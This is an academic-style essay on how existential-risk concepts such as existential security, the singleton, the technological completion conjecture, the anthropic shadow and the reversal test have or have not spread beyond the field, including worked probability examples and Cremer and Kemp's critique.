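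In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) explain that Sears built on securitisation theory, which holds that leaders can justify exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to the survival of a thing people value. Hobson and Corry doubt that this logic can be safely extended from the state to humanity. Somebody has to decide who speaks for humanity, and they fear that a "global security elite" would do so within the existing hierarchy of states. They also distinguish threats, which are direct and looming, from risks, which are only possibilities of future harm, so measures against risks can spread everywhere and never end. This criticism applies even more strongly to Ord's concept, because protection that must last for ever could become a permanent emergency.

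### How far Ord's concept has spread

Counting uses of "existential security" would greatly overstate Ord's influence, since the count would include studies of religious decline and articles that follow Sears. *What is existential security* reports a web search for the phrase together with "existential risk" in February 2020, just before *The Precipice* came out. In the first two pages of results, only MacAskill's podcast used the phrase in roughly Ord's sense. Most of the other results called climate change an "existential security risk".

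Security studies has taken up the phrase "existential security" mainly from Sears. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) calls existential security an "emergent security studies framework", citing Sears, and applies it to nuclear weapons. He also describes it as a state of "high security" against threats to humanity, which is close to Ord's meaning, though he may not have taken it from Ord.

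Ord's reasoning has spread a little further than his term. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks how the world could reach a state with "no significant year-on-year risk of human extinction", how it could avoid authoritarianism or lock-in, and how to carry out a long reflection. These questions cover nearly all of Ord's programme, though limited to extinction. But the agenda cites Bostrom's 2019 paper and an earlier text on the long reflection by Hilary Greaves and colleagues, so it comes from people who already know the field well.

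Economics offers a clearer case of borrowed reasoning, although the idea is Sagan's rather than Ord's. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) includes a "time of perils" in a cost-benefit model of scientific research. In the main version, the perils begin in 15 years. If they begin next year instead, the return on science is about 5 per cent lower in one case and essentially unchanged when the model uses superforecasters' estimates of the danger. The model is about when the danger starts rather than whether it ends, which is the subject of Ord's concept.

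No government document or official AI policy is known to have used "existential security" in Ord's sense by 2026. The closest official counterpart is probably the American Act's requirement to forecast whether catastrophic risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. The direction of risk is part of Ord's test, but Congress didn't ask whether the risk would stay low afterwards. Legislators could also want such a forecast without having heard of Ord.

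## Terms seldom used outside the field, and why

Ord's reasoning about existential security has at least been used in a research agenda on AI. Four other concepts seem to have had even less use outside existential-risk studies: Bostrom's four classes of disaster, the "singleton", the technological completion conjecture and the "anthropic shadow". The evidence on all four is thin. Citation counts usually cover whole papers, so they can't show which ideas readers took up.

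### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom took the names of his 2002 classes of existential risk from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "Not with a bang but a whimper" and from the title of a philosopher's book on general relativity. Most governments would recognise only one class at once, the bang, or sudden extinction, because the other three are ways of failing to reach posthumanity or to make good use of it.

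Someone who doesn't regard posthumanity as a goal has little use for these distinctions. A comfortable but disappointing posthuman world, for example, has no obvious place in the American Act of 2022.

Bostrom himself proposed a different set of classes in 2013, based on "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity could die out before reaching maturity, never reach it because of collapse or stagnation, reach it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it and then be ruined. These classes describe mostly the same outcomes in plainer language, so other writers had less reason to keep the old names.

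### The singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to defeat any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that people everywhere enforced on one another. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

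These arrangements have little in common except that each could solve problems that a divided world cannot, such as arms races. The main danger Bostrom described is that a bad singleton would lack the outside pressures that can correct a badly run country, such as emigration, the example of a more successful neighbour or intervention from abroad. He thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, partly because people have moved from bands to chiefdoms to states and then to international bodies. The move to international bodies is weak support for this view, since their members have kept most of their power.

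Effective altruists use the term "singleton" enough for the EA Forum to have an entry on it. Outside that community, a magazine column, Splice Today's *A Future World Order* (2024), explained it to general readers. Scholars of international relations may have used it too, but they already had the term "world government", and people debating one rarely need a word that also covers superintelligent machines. Bostrom himself used the term "global governance" when he wrote for a policy journal in 2019.

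### The technological completion conjecture

This conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important capability technology can offer, unless research effectively stops. Sandberg used it to explain why the order of inventions matters. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) reasoned that even if funders neglect a technology, general progress will eventually make it easy enough to develop with very little effort. The conjecture would be false if some important capability stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if nobody ever chose to develop it. It does not predict whether people will use what they can build.

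The essay appeared in two collections on the philosophy of technology and in a journal of geopolitics, so people outside the field had several chances to read it. But scholars of science and technology mostly reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic regardless of what people choose. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp treat the conjecture as a case of determinism. Their counterexample is weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty against hostile uses seems to have curtailed further research.

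Bostrom could reply that he explicitly avoided strong determinism, and that fifty years is a short time for a claim about the long run. But this would make the conjecture almost impossible to refute, because any missing technology may still arrive, and it would give a regulator no guidance about the next twenty years.

Some writers make a similar assumption without using the name. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2023) assumes that, given enough resources, people will build any technology that physics allows. An engineer could easily assume this without having read Bostrom.

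### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record understates the risk of the worst natural disasters, because a disaster that ended the line of life leading to humans would have left no one to find its traces. The paper appeared in *Risk Analysis*, a journal for specialists in risk.

Their simplest model has one possible disaster, such as a huge volcanic eruption. It happens with probability P, and if it does, humans survive with probability Q. Among worlds that still have observers, the share with an eruption in their past is

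PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the chance of an eruption, P, is 50 per cent and the chance that observers survive it, Q, is 10 per cent, and imagine 1,000 planets. The eruption happens on 500 of them, and observers survive on 50 of those. The other 500 planets also have observers, which makes 550 in total. Only 50 of these, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past, so the true chance is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their records. The gap widens as the disaster becomes deadlier.

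| Chance of surviving the eruption | Surviving worlds with an eruption in their past | How many times higher the true chance of 50% is |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 1 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 50.5 |
| 0% | 0% | No limit |

Anthropic shadow applies to hazards that could have wiped out our ancestors and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Ćirković and colleagues list asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares. The effect hardly changes the estimated risk of a collision with a black hole, because that estimate comes from astronomy.

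They also used it against an argument that particle colliders are safe. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays with more energy than any collider had struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues objected that nobody would be here to notice if they had. They preferred a method Max Tegmark and Bostrom published in *Nature* in 2005. If planet-destroying events were frequent, observers would mostly find themselves on planets that formed early, before such an event could happen. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that these events are rare.

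### Whether the shadow is real

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record is a fair guide to the rate of disasters. Survivors do tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate would produce, as Ćirković and colleagues say. But long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose 1,000 dangerous planets each have a 50 per cent chance of an eruption in each period, and 1,000 safer planets each have a 9 per cent chance. Observers on either kind have a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. After ten periods, observers remain on two or three of the dangerous planets and about 430 of the safer ones. Of the planets that still have observers, about 39 safer ones and one dangerous one will have had exactly one eruption. Observers who find one eruption in ten periods should therefore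 conclude that they probably live on a safer planet, and they would probably be wrong to multiply the observed rate by 5.5.

The figure of 5.5 is instead what survivors would see if the true chance were already known to be 50 per cent. Thomas compares the error to reading a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

The count assumes that both kinds of planet exist. If every planet faces the same unknown risk, a large enough universe will contain survivors whichever figure is right, and the answer depends on whether people can treat their own existence as evidence. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chance still applies, as it would for a Martian who had watched Earth survive, but he acknowledges that philosophers disagree about such cases. His objection still makes it unsafe to raise an estimate just because observers could not have seen the worst outcome.

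It is hard to tell whether hazard scientists use the idea. Besides the *Nature* paper, Thomas discusses a 2019 study in *Scientific Reports* by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall, who used our species' survival for about 200,000 years to estimate the natural risk of human extinction, and checked whether the shadow could have distorted the result. Both journals are read far beyond the field, but both papers had authors from the Oxford institute. It is unclear whether any volcanologist or asteroid researcher has changed an estimate because of the shadow. Asteroid researchers have less need to, because they can now search for asteroids directly instead of relying on craters.

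### The reversal test

Bioethicists, by contrast, have taken up an idea that Bostrom and Ord (2006) developed in *The reversal test* to detect status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things as they are. In an experiment they cite, researchers gave students one of two rewards at random. About 90 per cent kept the one they had, although roughly half would be expected to prefer the other.

Suppose someone opposes a drug that would make people more intelligent. The reversal test is to ask her whether it would be better to make people less intelligent. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present level happens to be about the best possible, and she should explain why. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. She may have a good answer, as Bostrom and Ord accepted in a passage quoted in LessWrong's *reversal test* entry.

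They also proposed a "double reversal test". In an example from the reference entry *Reversal test*, a disease threatens to shorten people's lives, and the government expands health services to prevent this. The disease then disappears. Anyone who thinks the government should keep the expanded services has a reason to favor expanding them even without the disease.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, reports that "many philosophers" had appealed to the reversal test, though he thinks it is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believed. Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, had already criticised it, and Hofmann (2020) argued that status quo bias may hold back new technology less than ethicists claim. These critics examined the test's reasoning as well as its name, so their disagreement is evidence of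 uptake. It is harder to judge how independent they were of Bostrom and Ord. Clarke, for example, was affiliated with another ethics centre at Oxford.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre when they posted *Democratising Risk* in December 2021. They argue that the field's dominant "techno-utopian" approach, as they call it, combines three minority views: transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, which favours the largest total well-being. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They admit that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanism if asked.

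Cremer and Kemp's best example is that a billion years of sustainable and fair life without major new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. They recommend separating research on how catastrophes happen from the ethical question of which futures are worth having. Kemp later followed this advice in *Climate Endgame*.

They argue that a vaguer definition, such as Ord's, does not solve the problem. They point out that *The Precipice* ends with an enthusiastic account of settling space and treats a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe. They credit Bostrom with at least stating his values openly. If they are right, the neutral wording that makes a definition easier to borrow may also hide its assumptions from the borrower.

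They also found that by May 2021, Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them, compared with 24 for a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues that proposed an alternative framework. They call the comparison imperfect, and the older papers had more time to collect citations. Allowing for age, Bostrom's papers still received about five times as many a year. But someone may cite the 2002 paper only for its definition of existential risk, and not for terms such as "shrieks".

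### Testing the explanations

A concept may spread because it fits a task that some institution already has, avoids contested premises, gives a clear instruction, has no established rival, or comes from people with useful connections. The table applies the first four explanations to this section's concepts. It covers too few cases to prove any explanation, but it can cast doubt on one.

| Concept | Existing task | Contested premise | Instruction | Rival term |
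|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crunches, shrieks and whimpers | None obvious | Posthumanity is the goal | None | "Collapse", "stagnation" |
| Singleton | None obvious | None in the definition | None | "World government" |
| Technological completion conjecture | Technology policy, loosely | Neglected technologies arrive anyway | None | "Technological determinism" |
| Anthropic shadow | Estimating natural hazards | Survival is no evidence of safety | Correct the estimate upwards | "Survivorship bias" |
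| Reversal test | Judging human enhancement | None in the test itself | Ask about the opposite change | None obvious |

A clear instruction seems to help a concept spread, but people also need a reason to use it. The principle of conformity and maxipok both give clear instructions, yet no law is known to follow either. Bioethicists had a reason to use the reversal test because they were already arguing about enhancement in 2006, and the test gave one side a question to put to the other.

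The anthropic shadow is the strongest challenge to the idea that other fields will adopt a concept if it fits a task they already have. Risk analysts already estimate how often disasters occur, and the paper that introduced the concept appeared in their own journal. But the paper acknowledged that accurate corrections for most real hazards would need more complex models, so it identified a bias without giving analysts a practical way to remove it.

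Contested moral premises have tended to change which parts of a concept outsiders borrow, rather than stop them from borrowing it. Congress kept "existential risk" but dropped lost potential from the definition. "Shriek" could not be adapted this way because the whole concept depends on posthumanity. Rival terms don't always prevent borrowing either. "Dual use" was well established in biology, but "information hazard" still entered an American policy in 2026, though it appeared only once and was not defined.

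Connections and money helped the field get attention. Cremer and Kemp report that by December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy had given over $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute and $99 million to work on biosecurity and pandemics. But connections alone can't explain why "existential risk" spread further than "shriek", since Bostrom introduced both terms in the same paper. The choice of which ideas to promote may explain more. Bostrom presented the vulnerable world hypothesis in a TED talk that had over 2.5 million views by the end of 2021, whereas his note on the singleton was a write-up of informal remarks.
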